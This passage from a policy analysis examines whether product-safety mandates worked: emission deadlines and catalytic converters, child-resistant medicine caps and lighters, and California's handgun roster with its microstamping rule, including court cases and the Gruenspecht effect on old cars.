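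Carmakers also had less opportunity to work together to hold back emission technology. The 1969 antitrust settlement had ended their agreement to share it, so a company could now keep an advantage over its rivals. Carmakers were no longer the EPA's only source of information. The agency ordered catalyst and reactor makers to hand over their own results, which covered 116 of the 500 test cars. Engelhard, a catalyst company, had found that unleaded petrol made converters far more practical, and it stood to gain if the limits survived. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes further assessments and hearings up to 1975, through which the agency built its own knowledge of what was possible.

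In 1972 General Motors was relying mainly on a cheaper type of catalyst, and the court thought it was behind Ford. It then committed heavily to converters, and a few years later it had taken the lead. Chrysler, which had embarrassed its rivals with the first exhaust controls of the 1960s, had fallen behind. Around 1977 Steve Albu, then a Chrysler engineer in Los Angeles, rented Ford and General Motors cars to show his superiors how much better they coped with California's limits. He told Hagerty that the difference between the General Motors cars and Chrysler's was "night and day".

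A fixed deadline does not guarantee success. The National Academies call California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars an example of overreach, because the state had to scale it back when carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price. The deadline set in 1970 was also ambitious, but Houdry's catalytic converter already existed, and the government could fix its worst problem by changing the fuel.

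### Stalling engines and wasted fuel

Cars of the early and middle 1970s often stalled after a cold start and hesitated when the driver pressed the accelerator. The National Academy of Sciences warned that these problems could affect safety, and that emission control systems for 1975 could reduce fuel economy by up to 12% compared with 1973 prototypes.

The converter was not the main cause. Before converters, carmakers adjusted timing and fuel mixture, as Chrysler had in the 1960s, and sent some exhaust back into the cylinders to reduce nitrogen oxides. The academy's 12% figure concerned this last method. Patrick Bedard, a motoring journalist, told Hagerty that in about 1974, before converters, a new Plymouth died while he was driving it and the car behind hit him.

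Part of the trouble came from how companies chose to comply. Some adjusted their engines to avoid the cost of a converter, or to rely on it less. General Motors made fuller use of the converter, and Albu found its cars much better to drive.

The deadline was still partly to blame. Paul Baltusis, a former Ford engineer, complains that rules of this kind make carmakers sell technology before they have finished developing it. Early converters could overheat without precise fuel control, and the equipment for it became common only around 1981. A later deadline would probably have meant better new cars, but also several more years of dirtier ones. The court feared that buyers would keep their old cars to avoid the new ones.

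Regulation raised vehicle prices but had little effect on the industry's performance, according to an analysis in Access Magazine. The analysis attributes between a fifth and a third of the rise in prices from 1967 to 2001 to rules on safety, emissions and fuel use combined.

### Did the deadline favour the wrong technology?

A converter cleans up the exhaust from a dirty engine. Some experts, inside and outside the industry, thought that only a different engine would solve the problem. In 1971 the carmakers unanimously told the EPA that the size of the cuts required for 1975 and 1976 ruled out a different engine. If they were right, Congress had in effect chosen an add-on device, even though it had written the law as a performance standard.

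Honda's CVCC ("compound vortex controlled combustion") engine is the best evidence against the American carmakers' claim that the 1975 emissions standards were impossible to meet. Each cylinder has a small extra chamber, where the spark plug lights a mixture rich in fuel. The flame then spreads into a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder, which burns slowly and fairly completely, so the engine produces less pollution to begin with. In *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader cited official EPA tests in which Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had easily met the standards while the American companies were making this claim.

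Honda had the same deadline as Detroit but not its multibillion-dollar investment in conventional engines, which Leventhal thought had made the American companies reluctant to change. More time might have helped them build something new, but it might equally have let them go on as before. Congress had hoped the Act would push them to study other engines. In a doctoral dissertation, Silvia (1980) concluded that their efforts fell short of what society needed, but he could not tell whether staying with the conventional engine in the mid-1970s had done harm.

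Later events suggest that the converter was a good choice. When three-way converters reached production cars, they were the only devices that could meet the original 1976 limits, including the one for nitrogen oxides, and they reduced fuel economy and performance less than most alternatives did. The short deadline may have deprived the public of some useful research on engines, but it did not commit carmakers to a dead-end technology.

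### What came early and what came late

According to Hagerty, new cars' average tailpipe emissions of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides fell from 14 grams a mile in 1965 models to 3 grams by 1975 and 1.5 by 1981. The converter was not responsible for all of the first drop, because engine changes had already achieved much of it by 1974. The second drop came as three-way converters, fuel injection and electronic controls spread. The switch to unleaded gasoline also reduced lead in city air. The air in Los Angeles contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now, according to Carlson.

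The main evidence that the deadline sped up the converter is how little had happened before it. Carmakers had not put the catalytic devices that California approved in 1964 in any new car. In 1967 the federal health secretary told Congress that emission technology tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) studied emission-control patents from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that the standards had stimulated invention. American firms also became more inventive relative to their foreign rivals. Patent counts can't show how many years the deadline saved, but several years is a fair guess because a working prototype had gone unused for over a decade.

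The limits themselves were late. In 1977 Congress put back the dates again and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides:

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act, in grams a mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Took effect in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Weaker limit of 1.0 took effect in 1981 |

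The same 1977 law gave carmakers less relief than they might have wanted, because it let other states with polluted air adopt California's stricter standards.

Some of the delay may have been deliberate. Puller cites several analysts, including Gerard and Lave, who claim that carmakers slowed innovation to delay the standards. The Japanese results suggest that at least some cars could have met the 1975 limits. The companies had a stronger case on nitrogen oxides. They had said from the start that meeting the 1976 limit would take a major breakthrough, and the three-way converter was one. Even then, Congress settled for a cut of about 75% instead of 90%. In 1990 it ordered a further 60% reduction by 1994, which brought the limit down to the original 0.4 grams eighteen years late.

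## Do childproof designs still protect children once the law requires them?

In 1970 the US Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act, and from 1972 aspirin makers had to use packaging that small children struggle to open. Manufacturers adopted the new caps quickly, so this law did not keep the safer product off the shelves. But in the 1980s the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that it had still failed to reduce harm from aspirin, because parents trusted the caps and took less care.

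Viscusi was probably right that some parents became careless, but later research on child deaths suggests that child-resistant caps still saved lives. The evidence is stronger for child-resistant cigarette lighters, which the US government has required since 1994.

### Panels of toddlers

*Chasing red herrings*, a study of how children open medicine vials, quotes the Act's definition of the required packaging. Children under five must find it "significantly difficult" to open the package, or to get a harmful amount out of it, within a reasonable time. The package must also be "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". A package can meet the definition even if some children get into it.

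Regulators turned this into a performance standard. Testers give the package to up to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, who have five minutes to open it. Those who fail watch an adult open it and get another five minutes, with permission to use their teeth. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still have failed after the second five. In a separate test, 90% of adults must open the package and close it again properly.

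As many as one child in five may therefore be able to open an approved bottle, which is why regulators call the caps "child-resistant" rather than "childproof". Congress also let adults who disliked the caps, such as people with arthritis, avoid them legally. A manufacturer may sell one size of a product such as aspirin with an ordinary cap, labelled for households without young children, and patients can ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap on a prescription.

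### The lulling effect

Behavioural offset can be rational, since a parent can reasonably take less trouble to hide a less dangerous bottle. Viscusi's "lulling effect" is the stronger claim that parents overestimated how well the caps protected children, so they could relax more than the caps justified and leave their children no safer, or even worse off.

In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), Viscusi compared poisoning rates among children under five before and after childproof caps arrived in 1972. Aspirin poisonings fell after the change, but they had already been falling, and he found no significant drop beyond that trend.

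Viscusi found a worse result for other painkillers. The paper's conclusion, reprinted by the political blog Wichita Liberty in *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, puts poisonings from analgesics at 1.1 per 1,000 young children in 1971 and 1.5 in 1980. Rising sales explained part of the increase, but 47% of it came from an upward shift beginning in 1972 that sales could not explain. Viscusi attributed this shift to the caps and estimated that it amounted to 3,500 extra poisonings a year. Wichita Liberty misreports these as 3,500 deaths, a serious mistake because children survive the great majority of poisonings.

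Viscusi argued that a childproof cap on aspirin could cause poisonings from other bottles because parents don't choose a separate level of care for each product. If they stop locking the medicine cabinet because the aspirin has a childproof cap, children can more easily reach everything else in it, including medicines with ordinary caps. He reported a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products.

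Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, again found no downward shift in poisonings from products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He also studied the wider work of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that took over the packaging rules in 1973. Any benefit was too small to estimate reliably, though he noted that the agency's rules covered only a small part of the accident problem.

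Viscusi suspected that careless storage was not the only problem and that the caps were also too hard to open. People might "leave the bottles open rather than grapple with caps" (quoted in Hood, 1990, *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety*). Leaving bottles open can do much more damage than careless storage, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose children in a city get hold of an aspirin bottle 1,000 times a year, and with ordinary caps they open it half the time. That makes 500 poisonings. A safety cap that only 15% of them can open reduces the number to 150. If parents become so relaxed that children get hold of bottles twice as often, there are 300 poisonings, still well below 500. But if parents also leave a quarter of those 2,000 bottles open, children get into all 500 of the open ones and 15% of the other 1,500, for a total of 725 poisonings, more than with ordinary caps.

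### Counting deaths instead

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, studied deaths instead of poisonings. In a 1996 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, he modelled the yearly death rate among children under five from swallowing oral prescription drugs between 1964 and 1992. He adjusted for how much of these drugs Americans took and for the long-term decline in accidental child deaths. The death rate was up to 45% lower than his model predicted it would have been without safety packaging, or about 24 fewer deaths a year.

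In a second paper, in 2002, Rodgers used a similar method to estimate that the packaging had reduced aspirin deaths among young children by 34%, preventing about 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990.

CPSC staff have made broader estimates with similar controls. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, after accounting for changes in consumption and the overall decline in the rate of fatal accidents. A later staff estimate exceeds 900.

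These estimates are much better evidence than the raw totals the agency has also publicised. CPSC's press release *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons* reported that aspirin deaths among young children had fallen by 72% since 1972, but some of that fall would have happened without the caps. Rodgers's 34% is less than half as large because he tried to exclude that part of the fall.

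### Why Viscusi and Rodgers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each economist counted. A toddler who swallows two aspirins and one who swallows thirty both count as poisonings, but the second is far more likely to die. A stiff cap delays a child, which may give a parent time to walk in. The review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (2026) describes the packaging as mainly a delaying mechanism, not a complete barrier. So poisonings could stay on their old trend while deaths fell, and both economists could be right.

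That can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers counted poisonings and still found a large benefit. Clarke and Walton (1979), in *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, used national health statistics and reports from poison control centres to compare poisonings before the caps with those two to three years afterwards. They estimated that the caps had reduced poisonings from baby aspirin by 45% to 55% and from other aspirin by 40% to 45%.

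This result may differ from Viscusi's mostly because the two use different baselines. Hood notes that child poisonings had been falling since the 1950s. If aspirin poisonings were already dropping by a fifth each year, they would nearly halve in three years without caps. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the caps with that whole drop, whereas Viscusi tested only whether the drop became steeper. But his method can miss a real benefit, which can be hard to distinguish from the trend when the rate is already falling fast and the data are noisy, so finding no significant effect doesn't show that there was none.

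Viscusi's result for other painkillers is less reliable than his result for aspirin. He adjusted for total sales but may not have adjusted for who was buying. If families with toddlers switched from aspirin to other painkillers faster than other households did, poisonings from those painkillers would rise faster than sales even if parents were as careful as ever. The number of recorded poisonings also depends on how many parents call for help, which may have changed during the 1970s. Viscusi conceded in 1985 that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

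Rodgers's death counts depend less on parents' willingness to report, but they also cover the whole country over time, with no comparison group of children exempt from the rule. Better emergency treatment for poisoning could have reduced deaths in the same years, and his adjustment for the general decline in accidental deaths would account for only some of that reduction.

He also measured deaths from the products with safety packaging, so his estimates would miss any extra deaths from products without it. But CPSC reported that young children's deaths from accidental poisoning by all household products had fallen by 63%, whereas a large spillover should have made them rise or at least hold steady. This is another raw figure, so it can't show how much the caps helped, but given this drop, Viscusi's spillover is unlikely to have cancelled out the lives saved.

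Rodgers has the better evidence on deaths, the harm that matters most. Viscusi's papers still give good reason to think that carelessness reduced the benefit. They may even be right that it offset most of the reduction in non-fatal poisonings, though Clarke and Walton's figures suggest otherwise.

### Caps that grandparents can open

Child-resistant caps work only if people close them. In a set of child poisonings from medicines, figures from the CDC, the federal public health agency, show that someone had not closed the cap properly in 18% of cases. In 25%, someone had moved the medicine to a different container, and in others the pills were lying loose. These figures support Viscusi's suspicion that people were getting around the caps. They can't show that people had become more careless since 1972, because some adults left bottles open before the law too.

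The original test made this problem likely. It used adults aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if most 65-year-olds struggled with it. Older people take more medicine, and young children visit them. According to CPSC's *Use Child Resistant Containers*, almost a third of the oral prescription drugs that young children swallowed by accident belonged to someone outside the immediate family, such as a grandparent.

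In 1995 the CPSC changed the test so that the adults taking it had to be between 50 and 70. The pass marks for adults (90%) and children stayed the same. Designers could no longer rely so heavily on strength, which toddlers and many older people lack. They had to use movements that an adult can learn but a small child finds hard to coordinate, such as squeezing a cap in the right place while turning it. CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide for health workers, describes the required packaging as child-resistant and "adult-friendly".

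In the invented city, the easy-to-close cap targets the quarter of bottles left open, where the law was doing the most damage. Telling parents to be more careful might also have helped, but it would have taken more persuasion, because the agency would have had to convince each new set of parents and grandparents.

The number of poisonings the new test prevented is much less certain. In 2004 American emergency departments still treated about 86,000 poisoned children under five, and about 55% of the cases involved products that already had to have safety packaging. That percentage is high partly because the law covers many of the medicines that families keep at home. If it covered every dangerous product, the figure would be 100% however well the packaging worked.

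### Lighters that small children can't work

In the late 1980s, children under five playing with cigarette lighters started about 5,900 house fires a year in the United States, killing 170 people and injuring 1,150. When the CPSC voted 3–0 to require child-resistant lighters, it expected the rule to prevent about 100 deaths a year. The rule applies to disposable and novelty lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994.

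The test resembles the one for medicine packaging. Children aged 42 to 51 months try to work a lighter that contains no fuel but makes a sound or lights up when they succeed, and at least 85% of them must fail for the design to pass. One common design has a metal shield that the user must press down before the spark wheel will turn. In the findings published with its rule, the CPSC (2012) accepted that adults might find the lighters harder to use and that some might switch to matches, at least temporarily, which would reduce the benefit.

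Before the rule existed, BIC, a large lighter manufacturer, commissioned a field test from Viscusi and Cavallo that gave reason to fear another lulling effect. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reported on 200 households with young children that tried out a child-resistant lighter. Parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37%, and nearly half thought that parents would be less careful about where they left the new lighters.

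But the mechanism was good enough to outweigh the drop in parents' care. In the test, 38% of the children could work an ordinary lighter and only 5% could work the new one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel that advantage. Viscusi and Cavallo expected injuries to fall by 50% to 85%, even with less careful parents.

After the rule took effect, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, compared fires from 1985–87 with fires from 1997–99. Fire departments across the country had reported every fire that a child started while playing with a lighter. More departments took part in the second period, so the raw number of fires could not show whether the problem had shrunk. Smith and her colleagues, who worked for the CPSC, used older children as a comparison group instead:

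| Age of the child who started the fire | 1985–87 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 fires (71%) | 144 fires (48%) |
| 5 and over | 33 fires | 154 fires |

Before the rule, young children started about 2.4 fires for every one that older children started, and afterwards they started about 0.94. The ratio fell to 0.39 of its earlier level, or 0.42 after adjusting for the changing ages of American children. Young children therefore started 58% fewer fires than they would have if their fires had followed the same trend as older children's. This estimate is imprecise because the first period included only 113 fires, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 77%.

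Smith and colleagues applied this result to national figures. Young children started about 2,400 cigarette-lighter fires in 1998. Dividing by 0.42 gives roughly 5,700 fires without the rule, so the rule prevented about 3,300 that year. They estimated that those fires would have killed 100 people, as many as the agency had predicted. They valued the total saving at $567 million, several times the roughly $90 million a year that the agency had expected the rule to cost.

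The comparison with older children helps rule out many other explanations. Falling smoking rates and better smoke alarms should have reduced fires started by both groups, and it is hard to think of anything except the rule that would have reduced fires started by four-year-olds so much more than those started by six-year-olds. If some six-year-olds also couldn't light the new lighters, the comparison understates the rule's benefit. However, the fire departments were not a random sample, and the agency was assessing its own rule.

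In separate hospital records, the rate at which emergency departments treated children under five for injuries from lighters was 78% lower after the rule than in the four and a half years before it. The rate fell by only 37% among adults, whom the mechanism was not meant to stop. The rate for young children had been rising just before the rule, so an existing decline can't explain the drop.

Lighters also suited this kind of rule better than medicine bottles did. A disposable lighter lasts two or three months, so those made before the rule soon disappeared from most homes. An adult who finds a bottle cap annoying can leave it off, whereas disabling a lighter's safety feature takes deliberate effort. Still, when investigators collected 59 child-resistant lighters that young children had used to start fires, they found that someone had disabled the safety feature on 13 of them.

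### What sales figures would have missed

By sales alone, the caps and the lighters were both quick successes. Sales figures would not have revealed open bottles or disabled lighters, and they would have missed any increase in poisonings from painkillers that the aspirin rule did not cover. The studies that tried to measure harm reached different answers partly because they chose different harms and baselines:

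| Study | What it counted in young children | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Walton | Aspirin poisonings | Earlier years | Down 40% to 55% |
| Viscusi, 1984 | Aspirin poisonings | Earlier trend | No significant extra fall |
| Viscusi, 1984 | Poisonings from other painkillers | Earlier trend, allowing for sales | Up by about 3,500 a year |
| Rodgers, 1996 | Deaths from oral prescription drugs | Modelled rate without safety packaging | Down by up to 45% |
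| Rodgers, 2002 | Deaths from aspirin | Modelled rate without safety packaging | Down 34% |
| Smith and colleagues | Fires started with cigarette lighters | Fires started by older children | Down 58% |

The result for lighters is the easiest to trust, largely because the CPSC began collecting data on fires nearly a decade before the rule took effect and recorded the child's age. If a regulator waits to collect data until people dispute a rule, the records needed to settle the dispute may not exist.

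Regulators can also learn where to act next by counting the harm from similar products that a rule doesn't cover. Fire departments in the second lighter study reported fires from every type of lighter, including the long-nosed "multipurpose" lighters used on barbecues, which the 1994 rule didn't cover. Young children playing with multipurpose lighters started an estimated 800 fires in 1998, causing about 20 deaths. The CPSC extended the child-resistance requirement to these lighters in December 2000.

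## When does a safety requirement keep older products on sale?

Most disposable lighters made before the 1994 rule were gone from American homes within months. Cars last for years and handguns for decades, so a rule that applies only to new ones takes much longer to work. If the rule also makes the new product expensive or impossible to produce, people will keep buying and using the old one.

Grandfathering can cover products people already own, such as a ten-year-old car, or old designs that factories still make and shops can keep selling new. California's handgun law exempted old designs. From 2013 to 2023, no new semiautomatic pistol design could qualify for the state's list of handguns approved for sale, and every semiautomatic pistol on the list was an older model exempt from at least one requirement.

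### What a California pistol had to have

California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999 bars dealers from selling a new handgun unless its model is on a state list called the roster. To be listed, a model must have a basic safety device and pass firing and drop tests. The legislature later added requirements for semiautomatic pistols, which load each round from a removable magazine.

Two of these additions took effect in 2007. A chamber load indicator shows whether a round is ready to fire, and a magazine disconnect stops the pistol from firing when the magazine is out. Both are meant to prevent accidents in which someone removes the magazine, assumes the gun is empty and pulls the trigger. The devices already existed, but some gun owners dislike the disconnect because it could stop the gun from firing in an emergency.

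The third addition was microstamping. Tiny characters inside the pistol stamp its make, model and serial number on each cartridge case when the gun fires, so police can trace a case left at a crime scene. This helps solve shootings but does not prevent accidents. *District Court Invalidates California's Unsafe Handgun Act*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that a criminal could file down or replace the firing pin.

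The legislature passed the microstamping requirement in 2007, to take effect in 2010 only if the state's justice department had certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology without patent restrictions. The department certified this on 17 May 2013. It later conceded in court that the certificate did not confirm that the technology itself was available.

New Jersey's requirement could take effect only after somebody delivered a production gun, whereas California's could take effect as long as patents didn't stand in the way. No company was making a pistol that stamped its cartridges, and ten years later there was still none, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) in *Boland v. Bonta*.

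The judge in that case, Cormac Carney, concluded that microstamping was not feasible on a large scale. He relied on Michael Beddow, a firearms examiner who had studied the technology as a graduate student in 2005. Beddow found that manufacturers would have to adapt it to each make and model. That shows microstamping would be costly and slow to introduce, but not that it is impossible. Beddow also knew of no manufacturer that had tried. As with the carmakers in Yao's model, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether gun makers can't comply or don't want to.

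### Eight hundred exempt handguns, or fewer

By March 2023 the roster listed 832 handguns. Only 32 had both a chamber load indicator and a magazine disconnect, and the state had added all of those before it began requiring microstamping. Carney described the other 800 as exempt handguns that the state now considered unsafe.

That overstates the problem, because the three requirements never applied to revolvers or single-shot guns. At the end of 2022, the roster listed 499 semiautomatic pistols, 314 revolvers and 16 single-shot handguns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2023) in the parallel case of *Renna v. Bonta*. So roughly 470 semiautomatic pistols were on sale without both features. Even these figures are inflated, because the roster counts the same gun in another colour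 as a separate model.

The list was also shrinking. Benbrook Law Group's *Fourth Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed for the challengers in *Renna*, gives totals for the end of 2013. Comparing them with the court's later figures shows that semiautomatic pistols disappeared much faster than other handguns:

| Type of handgun | Models at end of 2013 | Models at end of 2022 | Change |
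|---|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic pistols | 883 | 499 | Down 43% |
| Revolvers and others | 390 | 330 | Down 15% |

Revolvers are a rough comparison group because they faced the same fees and basic tests but not microstamping. The gap between pistols and revolvers suggests that the freeze on new pistols caused much of the harm, though pistol designs may also change more often.

The exemption itself sped up the decline. It covers only the exact design that the laboratory tested, so a modified gun can lose its place on the roster. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that manufacturers must certify every year that they have changed nothing. According to Benbrook Law Group, even a new supplier or a minor manufacturing change can get a model removed. A company that wanted to improve an old pistol therefore had to either leave it unchanged for California or submit the improved version as a new model,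 which could not qualify after 2013.

The exemption also gave manufacturers little reason to add the required features. An established company could keep selling its old pistols in California and its new ones in other states. An industry witness told Carney that companies would not spend money on features their customers didn't want. Ordinary Californians could still buy unlisted pistols second-hand, often from police officers, who are exempt from the law. One plaintiff said these usually cost two or three times as much as new ones in other states.

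### The case for the roster

The state argued that its law was not a ban, because Californians could choose from hundreds of listed handguns. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had accepted much the same argument in 2018 when it upheld all three requirements. It reasoned that buyers could still get a working gun for self-defence, "just not the exact gun they want".

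The state also cited studies indicating that chamber indicators and magazine disconnects could have prevented some accidental shootings. Carney called the benefit speculative because so few listed guns had the features. But few had them partly because the law exempted old designs and then, from 2013, kept new ones off the list. The features' rarity shows that the law did a poor job of spreading them, but it isn't evidence that they don't work.

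Carney also noted that most California police officers, including the state's witness, carried unlisted handguns. This is awkward for California, as the exemption for police officers was for New Jersey. But it is weaker evidence about households, because a trained officer may reasonably want a pistol that fires without its magazine, while a parent worried about a curious child may not.

In 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the state's gun laws as a whole, saying they had helped bring firearm deaths to record lows, according to CALÓ News. Even if he is right, that is little evidence about the effect of the roster itself. Nobody has shown that the roster increased accidental shootings either. Buyers in other states could choose newer pistols, but most of those also lacked the two safety features.

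In March 2023, Carney in *Boland* and Judge Dana Sabraw in *Renna* ruled that the three requirements probably violated the Second Amendment. To meet the Supreme Court's historical test, the state compared its rules with early laws that required inspectors to test gun barrels and limited how people stored gunpowder. Carney found neither kind of law similar enough. The judges therefore based their rulings mainly on history rather than on whether the features save lives.

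Sabraw left the 1999 tests and fees in place. In *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law Requiring Certain Safety Features for Handguns*, the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2023) agreed with the result on microstamping but thought the other two features might be harder to decide. The center also pointed out that, because guns "in common use" are protected, a state's lawful restriction on a new type of gun might become unconstitutional once enough people in other states had bought one.

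### New pistols arrive

The state appealed, and the Ninth Circuit restored the chamber indicator and magazine disconnect requirements while it considered the case. The microstamping requirement stayed blocked, according to *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), an announcement by CRPA, the gun-rights group that brought the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) in a separate federal lawsuit against the roster says the whole injunction was suspended. CRPA's account is more likely right, because the state had asked for only a partial suspension.

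New pistols soon began to appear on the list. CaliRoster's *Updates* (2026), on an anonymous website that tracks the list, reports that popular models from Springfield, SIG Sauer and Smith & Wesson were added in late 2023. On 3 September 2026 the state added 25 more: 20 from Smith & Wesson, three from SIG Sauer and two versions of the Biofire smart gun. Several are minor variations, and the two Biofires appear to differ only in colour.

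These pistols presumably have a chamber indicator and a magazine disconnect, because the two older requirements were in force. Manufacturers were evidently willing to build both features into pistols for California once they no longer had to add microstamping too. So for ten years, the microstamping requirement, which nobody met, had kept out pistols with two safety features that companies could provide. It would also have kept out Biofire's gun, no matter how well the gun recognised its owner.

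California also changed its law. In September 2023, according to CaliRoster, the state removed microstamping from the roster's requirements and made it a separate duty that depended on a finding that the technology was viable. The state's justice department made that finding in July 2025, and the duty is due to begin on 1 January 2028, a date the U.S. Department of Justice confirms. New pistols could probably keep joining the roster until then even if the injunction ended tomorrow. CRPA, however, credits the roster's reopening entirely to its lawsuit and warns that the roster would freeze again without the injunction.

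The new law sets a better condition for requiring microstamping than the old one did, because it depends on whether the technology works and not only on whether patents block it. CaliRoster reports that since January 2026 the state has accepted applications from companies that want to make the microstamping parts. Like the outside firms that developed California's first exhaust devices, these suppliers have no sales of the existing product to protect. But gun makers would still have to adapt their designs to use a viable part, and the fixed date will arrive whether or not they have done so.

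The appeal was still undecided in September 2026. The judges heard it in August 2023 and then waited for a case about large-capacity magazines, which was decided in March 2025. Both sides filed their last briefs that spring, and the list of filings in Michel & Associates' *Boland v. Bonta* shows no ruling since.

### How stricter rules can keep dirty cars on the road

California's unlisted pistols became expensive second-hand because buyers couldn't get them new. A rule can also raise the price of used products by making new ones more expensive. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who showed how it happens with cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982).

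Suppose an old car needs a $900 repair. It would be worth $1,000 once fixed, and a scrapyard will pay $200 for it as it is. Repairing it would leave the owner $100 ahead, less than the scrapyard pays, so the owner scraps it. Now suppose a stricter emission standard makes new cars more expensive. Some buyers look for a used car instead, and the old car's value once fixed rises to $1,200. Repairing it would now leave the owner $300 ahead, more than the scrapyard pays, so the car stays on the road.

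Gruenspecht studied the tighter federal emissions limits for 1981 car models, which took effect after Congress had postponed the original Clean Air Act deadlines. He found that the limits could raise total emissions for some years by keeping older cars on the road longer, even though each new car was cleaner.

In a hypothetical town, residents always have 1,000 cars and drive them all equally. The cars are all old at first, and each emits 10 units of pollution a year. New cars emit only 2 units, and residents replace 100 old cars a year. The government then tightens the standard for new cars to 1 unit, which raises their price, so residents replace only 80 old cars a year.

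| Year | Emissions under the existing standard | Emissions under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,200 | 9,280 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 11 | 2,000 | 2,080 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| 13 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The stricter standard makes the town's air dirtier for eleven years. After that it cuts pollution by up to 1,000 units a year, but these cuts don't offset the earlier increase until year 16. The standard would therefore look like a failure in a study that stopped after ten years, and like a success from the start in one that covered only new cars.

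The result depends on how many people delay replacing their cars. If residents still replaced 89 cars a year, the stricter standard would reduce emissions from the first year. The result also depends on how clean new cars already are. In the example, tightening the standard cuts emissions by 1 unit for each new car, but each delayed replacement adds 8. If new cars had been as dirty as old ones before the rule, delaying a purchase would have added no pollution. The Gruenspecht effect is therefore a stronger objection to tightening a rule that already works than to introducing a first rule.

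Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but usually smaller than in this example. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem used changes in petrol prices to estimate how much a used car's value affects whether its owner scraps it. They calculated that 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from American fuel-economy standards would be lost because people kept older vehicles longer.

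### Ending the exemption

The most direct remedy is to set a date after which even old designs must comply, so that a manufacturer that does nothing loses its sales. But this works only if companies can meet the requirement. If California had ended the exemption when microstamping began in 2013, its shops would have had no new semiautomatic pistols to sell. The state would also have lost one of its better arguments in court, because the Ninth Circuit's 2018 decision relied partly on the exempt pistols still being available.

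Ending the exemption for products people already own is even harder. California required crankcase devices on used cars in 1965, but angry drivers got the law weakened within months.

Governments can instead phase the exemption out. In 2020 California's legislature ordered the state to remove three exempt pistols from the roster for each new semiautomatic pistol added. The rule removed no pistols while the microstamping requirement kept every new one off the roster. Thinking Afield's *Federal Judge Grants SAF Preliminary Injunction in Cal. Handgun Roster Case* reports that Sabraw blocked the rule in *Renna* but put his order on hold. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice described the rule as a current requirement.

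If three exempt pistols are removed for each new model added, removing all of the some 470 exempt pistols would take about 157 new models. About five pistols with the two safety features were added each year between 2007 and 2013, and at that pace the process would take some 30 years. Each safer pistol also leaves buyers with two fewer models to choose from, which gives people who like the older ones a reason to resent it. A timetable that removed the oldest designs on set dates would avoid this, if enough compliant pistols were on sale by then.

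A smaller change would let manufacturers improve an exempt product without losing the exemption. California has tried something like this in its law against pistols that criminals can easily convert into machine guns. Since July 2026, the law has banned dealers from selling most Glocks. According to CaliRoster, manufacturers have until January 2027 to redesign affected pistols on the roster and resubmit them without meeting the newer requirements. The redesigned pistols can still lack some safety features, but manufacturers can make them harder to convert.

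Finally, the government can pay people to give up the older product. Suppose the town with the stricter standard offers $500 to anyone who scraps an old car and buys a new one, and replacements rise from 80 back to 100 a year. First-year emissions fall to 9,100, lower than under either standard without the payment. The town spends $50,000, but 80 of the 100 owners would have replaced their cars anyway, so each extra replacement costs the town $2,500.

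## What happens when buyers reject the device or one firm owns it?

From August 1973, nearly every new car sold in the United States would start only if the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Belt use in those cars roughly doubled, but buyers revolted, and Congress banned the requirement fourteen months later. Saws that stop when the blade touches skin met less resistance from buyers, but one company held the patents. In 2025 the government abandoned plans to require them, 22 years after the company had asked for such a rule.

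### The car that would not start

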